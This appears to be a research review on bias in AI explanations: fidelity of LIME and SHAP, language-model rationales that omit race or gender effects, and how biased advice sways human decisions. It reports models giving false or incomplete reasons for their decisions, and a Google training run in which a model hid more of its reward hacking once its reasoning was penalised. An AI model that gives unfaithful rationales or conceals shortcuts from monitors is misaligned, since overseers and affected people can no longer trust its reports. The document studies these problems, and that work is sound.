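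Newer models can also agree with people's answers while giving different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected judgements and reasons from people and language models on 500 moral questions. The models often gave the same answers as the majority of people, but differed systematically from them in how much attention they gave to considerations such as harm, promise-keeping and what people deserve. The study compared the models only with the majority of annotators, so it doesn't show whether the models' reasons were closer to those of particular groups.

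### When explanations fit some groups less well

Like LIME, many post-hoc methods fit a simpler model that imitates the original. Fidelity measures how closely the simpler model matches the original, for example by the share of people for whom both make the same prediction. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether fidelity differs between groups, using data from four real settings. The original models were either logistic regressions, which add up weighted features, or neural networks.

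The table shows the difference in fidelity between groups, in percentage points, when LIME explained each model. For the five racial groups, it gives the average difference over all pairs of groups.

| People in the data | Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in a census | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law students | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
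| Intensive-care patients | Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Criminal defendants | Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME's average fidelity was above 84% in every setting, which could give users false confidence. For the neural network that predicted bar exam results, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. Two other methods, which imitate the original model across the whole dataset instead of around one person at a time, were 11.5 and 13.5 points less faithful for their worst-served group in the same setting. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

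SHAP showed no such differences when it used all the features, because its contributions then add up exactly to the original model's output. Differences appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer features. Such limits are common because people find short explanations easier to use. Van den Bulck and colleagues, for example, gave their language models only the three most important SHAP scores for each person.

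### Why low fidelity is misleading

For an individual, low fidelity means that the simple model may give reasons for a decision the original model did not make. If fidelity is 95% for men and 75% for women, this happens to one man in 20 and one woman in four.

Low fidelity can also make an unfair model seem fair. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a simple relationship between the two. Let B(x) be the original model's decision about a person, with 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable. Let E(x) be the simple model's version of that decision, and let ε(x) = E(x) − B(x) be its error. Averaging over each group and subtracting one average from the other gives

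(men's rate − women's rate) in E = (men's rate − women's rate) in B + (men's average ε − women's average ε)

In the earlier invented example, a hiring model recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a difference of 10 percentage points. Suppose a simple model copies every decision about the men but wrongly shows eight of the rejected women as recommended. The simple model then recommends 48% of the women, and the difference shrinks to two points. A reader who examined only the simple model would greatly underestimate the disparity, even though its fidelity for women is 92%.

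Errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the simple model also showed eight recommended women as rejected, fidelity for women would fall to 84%, but the apparent difference would return to the correct 10 points. Similarly, in the census data, LIME's fidelity to the neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its average error differed by only 0.8 points. It would therefore misrepresent many individual decisions about one sex while showing the overall disparity fairly accurately. Across all the settings, the largest difference in average error was 4.9 points, for the law students.

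### What causes the differences in fidelity?

One likely cause is that other features reveal group membership. In all four datasets, Balagopalan and colleagues could predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining features much better than chance. When they used only ten intensive-care features that revealed little about sex, the differences in fidelity fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. But a second measure, based on how well the simple model ranked patients by risk, still differed by up to 6.6 points.

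Making the original model fairer had similarly mixed results. For the law students, it reduced the difference in fidelity from 7.4 to 0.8 points when a small decision tree imitated the neural network, but the ranking measure did not improve. Retraining LIME with more weight on the cases it got wrong reduced the differences on three of the four datasets.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations to select law students. They estimated that unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. This is not evidence about real admissions officers, because the researchers assumed that explanations influence the officer's accuracy and took the size of that influence from experiments on a different task.

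### How large are the gender differences in highlights?

Dhaini and colleagues audited highlights in text and found significant gender differences in most runs. This may exaggerate the problem, because in 2,940 of the 5,040 runs the model only had to identify the gender in a sentence.

The differences were also often small. The researchers counted a difference as considerable if Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was at least 0.2. That is the usual threshold for a small effect. The difference was considerable in 59% of the runs with SHAP and 57% of those with LIME, compared with 49% for the best of the six methods.

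The explanations did not consistently disadvantage women either. In the gender-identification task, sentences about women tended to have better explanations on three measures, with lower scores on two where lower is better and higher scores on one where higher is better.

The study was published in 2025, but it tested BERT, three related models and GPT-2, all much smaller than current language models. The largest, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million parameters and showed fewer differences on some tasks. This gives some reason to expect smaller differences in newer models, but five models aren't enough to establish a trend.

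### False reasons from language models

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on written rationales from more recent models. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, covering credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission, and had five language models explain each decision. To find the causes of any differences, they wrote three versions of each prompt. One gave the person's true sensitive attributes, one left them out, and one changed a single attribute, for example by describing a girl as a boy.

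There were 19 significant differences between groups in the accuracy of the explanations. None occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, whose explanations were correct about whether a feature had helped or hurt the person in 98.6% and 94.4% of cases, respectively. The figures were only 71.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.2% for Ministral 14B.

The models' errors usually followed from a person's other features. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes about work experience, for example, affected employees aged 21 to 30 more than older employees, because more of the younger ones had one to five years of experience. It correctly explained the most important feature for 34% of the younger employees and 67% of the older ones. When the researchers described the younger employees as older but left everything else unchanged, the figure stayed about the same, at 32%, so the model was not reacting to age itself.

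Some models also produced false reasons when the evidence didn't support the decision. For a third of the students, all three of the most important features counted in favour of passing. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large generated rationales that described some of these strengths as risks, and that told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". All three features favoured passing for 44% of students in poor health, compared with 25% of other students, so those in poor health were also more likely to receive a false explanation.

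Leaving out the sensitive attributes did not solve this problem. GPT-4o-mini told some employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few. It did so in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt left out these attributes, but in only 6 when the prompt included them.

### Unequal content and tone

Differences in what the explanations covered were more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most faithful model, accounted for 17 of the 34 significant differences. When it explained law school rejections, it often added that gender and race had played no part in the decision. It did this for 38% of non-white applicants but only 12% of white applicants. When the researchers described the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%, so race caused the difference.

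The explanations were limited to 250 words, so a disclaimer left less room for useful information. Explanations with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without one. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of these features when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it didn't.

The researchers also found six significant differences in tone, which they measured by counting positive and negative words. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.1's explanations averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. Describing the girls as boys lowered the average to 0.36. The difference disappeared when the prompts did not mention sex.

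Van den Bulck and colleagues did not test whether readers notice such differences. They also point out that some differences are legitimate. For instance, women more often had good undergraduate grades, and an explanation that mentions a woman's good grades describes her own record, which is easier to defend than a disclaimer that depends on her race.

Newer models now outperform all five. The false statements may become rarer as models improve, since the two most faithful models already showed no significant differences in accuracy. There is less reason to expect differences in coverage to become rarer, because half of them came from the model that was best at stating whether a feature had helped or hurt.

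### Do names change the explanation?

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* reports much broader differences, but its main test can't establish them. The study gave five language models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical care, credit and legal decisions. Each scenario stated a decision for the model to explain and had two versions that differed only in the person's name or description. All eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty, showed highly significant differences.

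However, the test used the absolute difference within each pair, which can't be negative. If one explanation has 80 words and the other 90, the difference counts as 10 whichever group received the longer one. Almost any change to a prompt will alter the length or wording of the answer, so the average difference would be above zero even if the models treated all groups equally. To rule this out, the study would have needed a comparison with pairs of names from the same group.

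The study also reports the direction of differences, which makes them more informative. Only 4 of the 25 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two. Explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct points than those for Christians, but this result came from only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were 2.2 words shorter than those for white people, but this difference was not significant. The average difference in tone was at most 0.04 for any group, on a scale from −1 to 1.

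### Stereotypes in step-by-step reasoning

The studies above mostly examined finished explanations, but stereotypes can also appear in a model's step-by-step reasoning. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* examined both the reasoning steps and the answers that models gave on BBQ. In many cases, models trained to reason amplified stereotypes, particularly on questions that didn't give enough information to answer them. In one example, a stereotype in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B contributed to a wrong answer. That model is small and dates from early 2025, so current models may do this more or less often.

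## Can a model be biased while its rationale looks clean?

Yes, in several experiments, language models changed their decisions when only an applicant's race or gender changed, yet gave reasons that mentioned neither. Researchers have reported unfaithful written reasoning since at least 2023. The problem is hard to spot because each rationale can seem reasonable by itself. A recruiter who reads that a candidate "lacks leadership experience" can't tell whether the model would have written the same about a candidate with a different name. To find out, researchers have to give the model two versions of the application that differ only in the name and compare its decisions.

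### Biased interviews, neutral reasons

Karvonen and Marks (2025) made this comparison in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using résumés of information technology workers. They changed the names to signal race (Black or white) and gender, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed framework for fair hiring.

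These instructions against bias worked in simple prompts, where interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about two percentage points in four open-weight models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions against bias, interview rates now differed by up to 12 points. When the prompt included a description of Meta from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points.

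Whenever such gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed all the phrases in the company descriptions that might have caused them, such as "people from all backgrounds" in Meta's.

Asking for reasons before the decision helped only sometimes. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they read Meta's description and answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason step by step first, but returned when the prompt also restricted interviews to the top 10%. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

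Karvonen and Marks then searched the reasoning for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They found none, even in the settings with significant gaps. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender for 63 résumés, and its reasoning mentioned neither trait for any of them. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently twice, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap.

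Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on difficult tasks, where the model needs the written steps to reach an answer. A model can screen a résumé without those steps, and most résumés contain enough strengths and weaknesses to justify either decision.

### Evidence from inside the models

A résumé can signal race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white. The colleges also differ in prestige and other respects, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models responded to race.

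Stronger evidence came from changing how the models represent race internally. A language model turns each token into a series of vectors, called activations. The researchers adjusted them as follows:

1. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction u, which roughly represents race in that model.
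2. They found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
3. As the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose the average position is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves to 4 along u, and the rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender.

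This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked for the college affiliations, although the researchers had calculated the directions from unrelated, artificial texts. The models had therefore probably inferred race from the colleges. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

This experiment used open-weight models, while the review of written reasoning covered commercial ones. The experiment supports the view that language models use race in these decisions, but it doesn't directly explain Claude 4 Sonnet's 63 changed decisions.

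### Finding factors that nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other factors that influence decisions but rarely appear in the reasoning. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
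2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes it. A quality check rejects factors whose two versions differ in other important ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the applications that the model approves only with the factor (n₊) and only without it (n₋). A statistical test determines whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain.
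5. Another language model checks the reasoning in these pairs. If it cites the factor in more than 30% of them, the researchers drop the factor.

With N applications, the effect is (n₊ − n₋) / N. For example, if a model approves 60 of 1,000 applications only with the factor (n₊) and 25 only without it (n₋), the effect is 3.5 percentage points. A single changed decision is weak evidence of bias, since 25 of the 85 changed decisions here went in the opposite direction.

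The researchers tested seven models on three tasks: hiring a software engineer, approving loans and admitting students to university. Every model was influenced by at least one factor that it rarely cited. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, and the table shows some of the larger ones.

| Decision | Model | Rarely cited factor | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Claude Sonnet 4 | Being a woman rather than a man | +5.1 points |
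| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Speaking Spanish | +4.0 points |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Belonging to an ethnic minority | +6.0 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Being proficient in English | +4.8 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Writing formally | +4.4 points |
| University admission | QwQ-32B | Being a woman rather than a man | +6.0 points |

The job description didn't ask for Spanish, and few auditors would have thought to check for it. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any consistent effect on decisions, so people still have to judge whether a factor is unfair. A university might reasonably care about how an applicant writes, while a lender would find it harder to defend a preference for formal language.

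Claude Sonnet 4 made opposite decisions on two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one because of the applicant's debt relative to income. It approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In pairs where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

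### How reliable are these rates?

All the gender effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities. This agrees with Karvonen and Marks, but the two results aren't fully independent because the hiring test used the same résumés. Several of the detected factors also signalled the same trait in different ways, such as by changing a pronoun or a first name. Neither study covered hiring for jobs such as nursing, where gender stereotypes differ.

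The individual effects are imprecise, and for about a third of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero. But the researchers set a strict significance threshold because they tested many factors, so they probably missed some smaller biases.

More importantly, the check for cited factors can't tell whether a model's statement about a factor is true. If a model writes that race is irrelevant, the check counts race as cited, and the factor may be dropped even if race did affect the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often made such statements, describing demographic details in loan applications as "noted but irrelevant". It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Falsely denying that a factor mattered could mislead readers more than not mentioning it.

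Grok's openness explains only part of its good result. The other six models had 30 rarely cited factors between them, and 27 of these did not count against Grok. Grok mentioned 10 of the 27 too often for them to count as rarely cited, and the other 17 had no significant effect on its decisions.

Training a model to reason doesn't seem to make it more likely to mention such factors. On loans, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, had as many rarely cited factors as a similar model without that training. All seven models date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

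Developers can also deliberately make a biased model's explanations look innocent. Arcuschin and colleagues included 40 deliberately hidden biases in a test of their method, and it found 34 of them. Comparing decisions on matched applications can therefore often expose a bias that is missing from the model's stated reasons.

### A pay gap that recommendations don't show

Biases that don't appear in the written text can also disadvantage women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Work history, education and skills were identical, but names, titles, pronouns and a few descriptive words differed, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five language models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimated a suitable salary for each version, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. In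 a separate request, they wrote a short recommendation.

Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The recommendations also described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency (qualities such as decisiveness). This looked like a similar bias, but the differences came mostly from descriptive words that the researchers had added to the résumés.

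In another test with 300 résumés, the researchers gave the male and female versions the same descriptive words. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior expert. These cues rarely had a significant effect on warmth or agency in the recommendations. An employer who checked only the warmth and agency of the recommendations could therefore wrongly conclude that the model treated men and women alike.

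This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hiring experiments, because the models did not write the recommendations to explain the salaries. But it suggests that an audit needs to cover every output an employer uses. These salary estimates favoured men, whereas the interview decisions in the other two studies favoured women. The models and prompts were different, however.

### Highlights can look sensible too

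Post-hoc highlights can also make a model's reasoning look better than it is. Researchers used SHAP and LIME to identify which features affected the decisions of machine-learning systems in a legal setting, and how this changed with the training data. They found that high accuracy and sensible highlighted features did not guarantee that a system had learned sound reasoning.

A biased model can have a clean-looking rationale, partly because a highlight shows which features mattered but not necessarily the rule that connects them to the decision. Suppose tenants are owed compensation if their landlord takes more than 14 days to repair a fault. A model might highlight the number of days, which is the right feature, but apply a limit of 30 days. If few training cases fall between 14 and 30 days, the model will still be highly accurate. A lawyer who saw the highlight would have no reason to suspect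 an error, and tenants who waited three weeks would wrongly get nothing.

A highlight on "years of experience" looks reasonable in a hiring decision, but the model may require so many years that it excludes most people who have taken time off to raise children. The highlight would still be faithful, because experience did determine the decision. To find the problem, someone would have to vary the number of years and see when the decision changes, or compare outcomes across groups. Few readers are likely to do this if the highlights look right.

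### Does penalising biased words hide the bias?

Developers might try to remove bias from written rationales by penalising certain words during training. An accident at Google suggests that this could make the rationales look less biased without making the decisions fairer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way of scoring well without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests but otherwise doesn't work. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

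During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of shortcuts are a good guide to their number, these figures suggest roughly that for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, its rationales mentioned about 89 and omitted 11. By the end it took 126, of which its rationales mentioned about 80 and omitted 46. Omitted shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones had fallen by only about 10%. A developer who counted only the suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

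The penalty on the reasoning was probably responsible, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A similar process could affect biased rationales. Suppose a developer penalises a hiring model whenever its rationale mentions gender. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using gender, or by using it without mentioning it. If the model learns from past decisions that favoured men, gender still helps it predict those decisions, so training rewards the second option. Its rationales might then look like those in the hiring experiments.

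However, the accident doesn't prove that this would happen. Training keeps reinforcing shortcuts because they help a model score well, but a gender bias that training doesn't reward might weaken along with the words that express it. The result also comes from a single small run that did not test social bias.

It also may not apply to extractive rationales, where a penalty that keeps "she" out of the rationale also keeps it out of the predictor's input, although proxies may remain. A language model that writes its reasons still reads the whole application, so a developer who penalises biased words in its rationales would need to test it on matched applications before and after training to see whether its decisions have changed as well.

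## Do readers take over the bias, and does it last?

Readers often adopt the bias in an AI system's recommendations, but it is less clear how much a biased rationale adds to this effect. In two experiments, highlights that revealed a model's bias did not reliably protect readers from it, and in one, decisions became slightly less fair. Some people also kept making an AI's mistakes after its help had ended, but they had seen its answers without any rationales.

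### Separating the recommendation from the rationale

A biased system can influence readers through both its recommendation and its rationale. Suppose that recruiters who decide alone interview men and women at equal rates. Recruiters who see a biased recommendation interview men 12 percentage points more often than women, and the gap is 15 points among recruiters who also see a rationale. The recommendation then accounts for 12 points of the gap and the rationale for 3. If the rationale made the bias obvious, the gap might shrink to 7 points, and the effect of the rationale would be −5 points.

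A study that compared only unaided recruiters with recruiters who saw both would show a gap of 15 or 7 points, but not what the rationale contributed.

### Following biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly recommendations alone can affect hiring. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Half were well-paid, "high-status" jobs such as nurse practitioner, and the others were "low-status" jobs such as housekeeper.

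In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which participants chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore chose both candidates from one group and one from the other.

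Each participant completed one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations. In one of these three, the AI recommended one candidate from each group. In another, it was severely biased and recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. In the third, it was moderately biased, with rates taken from three real language models that rank documents. These models mostly preferred white candidates, unlike the models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments. Some participants saw the opposite preference.

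The table gives the estimated probability that participants chose more white candidates than others.

| Candidates the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| One from each group | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Mostly the other group | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Only white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Only the other group | 9.3% | 13.8% |

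People followed severe bias about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status jobs. With moderate bias, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's own rates. Which group the AI favoured made little difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. An exploratory analysis showed no sign that hiring experience made a difference.

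These figures probably overstate how often a recruiter would follow a biased AI against the evidence. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants didn't have to choose a weaker candidate to follow the AI. Anyone who accepted its two choices and added a third candidate also reproduced its bias automatically. The result is most relevant to close decisions, which are common when many applicants are qualified.

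In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, a green check or a red cross showed whether the AI recommended a candidate. The instructions mentioned that there might also be information about why, but the researchers varied only the recommendations, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a rationale.

They also tested an intervention, the implicit association test, in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Their reaction times indicate how strongly they associate, for example, white people with high status. Some participants took the test before screening résumés and others afterwards. The University of Washington announced that bias "dropped 13%" when people took the test first.

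The paper's statistics are weaker. The order of the tasks affected how much people's preferences differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant. The 13% refers to a trend, such as a 13.0% increase in preference for Black candidates for high-status jobs. It also combines rounds with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist biased recommendations in particular.

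### Highlights that reveal the bias

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, varied the bias of the recommendations and whether they came with a rationale. Participants acted as travel agents and bid on one-night stays in New York City. Each listing had 21 features, including the host's race, the number of beds and the review scores. The client had a budget of $200 or $250, and the host had a minimum price that the participant couldn't see. If the bid was at least that high, the participant earned half the difference between the budget and the bid, and otherwise earned nothing. The best strategy was to predict the host's minimum price and bid no more than necessary.

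The listings and prices came from Airbnb. Black hosts charged $136.50 on average and white hosts $196.80. A gap of about $27 remained when the researchers matched listings by neighbourhood, number of bedrooms, reviews and other features. A model trained to predict these prices will tend to predict lower prices for Black hosts. The researchers trained one model without restriction, which they called the high-bias model, and a low-bias model to come close to demographic parity, so that its predictions would be distributed almost identically for Black and white hosts.

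The study had five groups of participants. A control group bid without AI. The others saw the predictions of either the high-bias or the low-bias model, with or without highlights computed by SHAP. Features that raised the predicted price had a red background, those that lowered it had a blue one, and darker colours meant larger effects. Wang and colleagues checked that the high-bias model's highlights consistently showed a relatively large reduction when the host was Black, so the bias was visible in the rationales.

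The researchers recruited 678 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They analysed 459 after excluding those who failed attention checks or bid less than $20. To measure fairness, they divided each bid by the client's budget and calculated

disparity = average for Black hosts − average for white hosts

Each participant bid on ten listings, including two that were very similar except for the host's race. The table gives median disparities. On a $200 budget, a disparity of −0.05 means that a participant bid $10 less for Black hosts' listings.

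| Participants compared | All ten listings | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bias model | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| High-bias model | −0.082 | −0.032 |
| No highlights | −0.011 | 0 |
| Highlights | −0.023 | −0.036 |

On a $200 budget, the median participant with the high-bias model bid about $16 less for Black hosts' listings, compared with less than $1 less for the low-bias model. Adding highlights increased the disparity from about $2 to about $5 across all listings, and from zero to about $7 for the matched pair. The effects of highlights were statistically significant (p = 0.025 for all listings and 0.032 for the pair) but less certain than the effects of bias.

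However, the figures for highlights combine users of the high-bias and low-bias models. To isolate the effect of highlights on readers of a biased model, we need to compare the high-bias groups with and without highlights. Wang and colleagues don't include this comparison in their list of significant differences between individual groups. For the matched pair, the high-bias group with highlights differed significantly from both low-bias groups, while the high-bias group without highlights did not. This suggests that the highlights made the bias more influential, but it isn't a direct test.

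### Why might highlights make bids less fair?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the highlights may have made the bias seem justified more than they exposed it. Participants may have seen the blue background on a host's race as evidence that the model had found a real pattern in the market. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the task, because Black hosts did charge less in the data and participants earned more if they predicted prices well. "Less fair" here means that bids were less equal, but such bids could still be good predictions.

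The same highlights might affect readers differently if race were unrelated to the correct answer, or if using it were illegal. A recruiter who saw "Black" marked as a reason for rejection would have no comparable incentive to treat it as useful information.

The researchers also examined whether people followed the AI more closely for one group than for the other. They measured the AI's influence on each bid as

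influence = (b − c) / (a − c)

Here a is the AI's predicted price, b is the participant's bid and c is the control group's average bid for the same listing. If the control group bid $160 on average, the AI predicted $120 and a participant bid $140, the influence would be (140 − 160) / (120 − 160) = 0.5, meaning the participant's bid was halfway between the control group's average and the AI's prediction.

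People were more willing to lower their bids on the high-bias model's advice when the host was Black. When this model predicted less than the control group had bid, its median influence was 0.092 higher for Black hosts than for white hosts, compared with a difference of −0.004 for the low-bias model. Highlights increased the difference in influence from 0 to 0.045, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061).

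Participants corrected some of the bias, since their bids were less biased than the AI's predictions. The stakes were low because a $25 reward in the game was worth 12.5 cents in real money. The study also had few Black participants, and Wang and colleagues caution against applying the results to very different decisions.

### Heatmaps that point to the wrong evidence

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared the same kind of biased predictions with and without a rationale. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease)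 was the cause.

Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the AI's predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. The heatmaps were post-hoc highlights marking the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps pointed to features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which can serve as a proxy for age because it is more common in old people. A clinician who understood the heatmap therefore had good reason to override the prediction.

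The table shows the change in the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, from 73.0% without AI.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (the figures in the table are rounded). The improvement wasn't statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have moderately improved accuracy or slightly reduced it. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

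The Hospitalist reports that the biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions patients did not have. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that clinicians chose the correct treatment 70.3% of the time without AI and 55.1% of the time with the biased model, with or without heatmaps.

A heatmap is harder to interpret than a coloured label that names the host's race. The clinician has to work out what the marked area shows and then realise that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know AI models could be systematically biased, so many may not have been looking for bias. The researchers suggested that a description in words might work better. The participants did not include radiologists, who are more used to reading X-rays.

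In this experiment, the biased prediction had a much larger effect than the heatmap (11.3 points compared with 2.3). Across all ten listings in the rental experiment, the difference between the high-bias and low-bias models was also larger than the difference between highlights and no highlights (0.078 compared with 0.012). For the matched pair, however, highlights made the larger difference (0.036 compared with 0.024), so the recommendation is not always the stronger influence.

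### Changing only the rationale

A rationale can also change decisions even when the recommendations stay the same. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) gave all participants the same AI predictions but varied the highlights. Some participants saw ordinary highlights from SHAP or LIME, while others saw unfaithful highlights that the researchers had altered to push decisions against a particular group.

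In each of the four tasks, between 65 and 92 people saw the altered highlights. Every participant judged 15 cases. Li and Yin measured error-rate disparity for both false positives (for example, wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend) and false negatives (wrongly predicting that a defendant would not).

| Task | Groups compared | Effect of the altered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Women and men | Greater disparity in false positives |
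| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | Black and white defendants | Greater disparity in false positives |
| Is this text biased? | Texts that lean Democratic or Republican | Greater disparity in false negatives |
| Is this text toxic? | Texts that target Black or white people | Possibly greater disparity in false positives (p < 0.1) |

The first three effects were significant at the 5% level. There were eight comparisons, two for each of four tasks, and chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one significant result. However, no task showed significant effects on both measures, so the influence was not uniform.

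Li and Yin's experiment is the clearest evidence that a rationale can itself make decisions less fair. The recommendations were the same, so they can't explain the result. But Li and Yin designed the highlights to influence people, which an ordinary biased model doesn't do, so the experiment doesn't show how often or how strongly biased rationales have this effect in normal use. Participants had little protection against the altered highlights, because they rated them about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones.

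Li and Yin also altered highlights to steer people towards decisions more likely to be correct. Accuracy improved significantly on every task except toxicity detection, where participants with ordinary highlights were already right more than 80% of the time.

The rationales in these three experiments were coloured features, feature scores or heatmaps. Written rationales could have a different effect, because a sentence can make a biased reason persuasive or state it so plainly that the reader rejects it.

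### Deciding alone after biased advice

A bias that people learn from an AI system may still affect their decisions after they stop using the system. Wang and colleagues tested for this in a second phase of their experiment. They told participants that their free trial of the AI tool had ended and asked them to bid on ten more listings without it.

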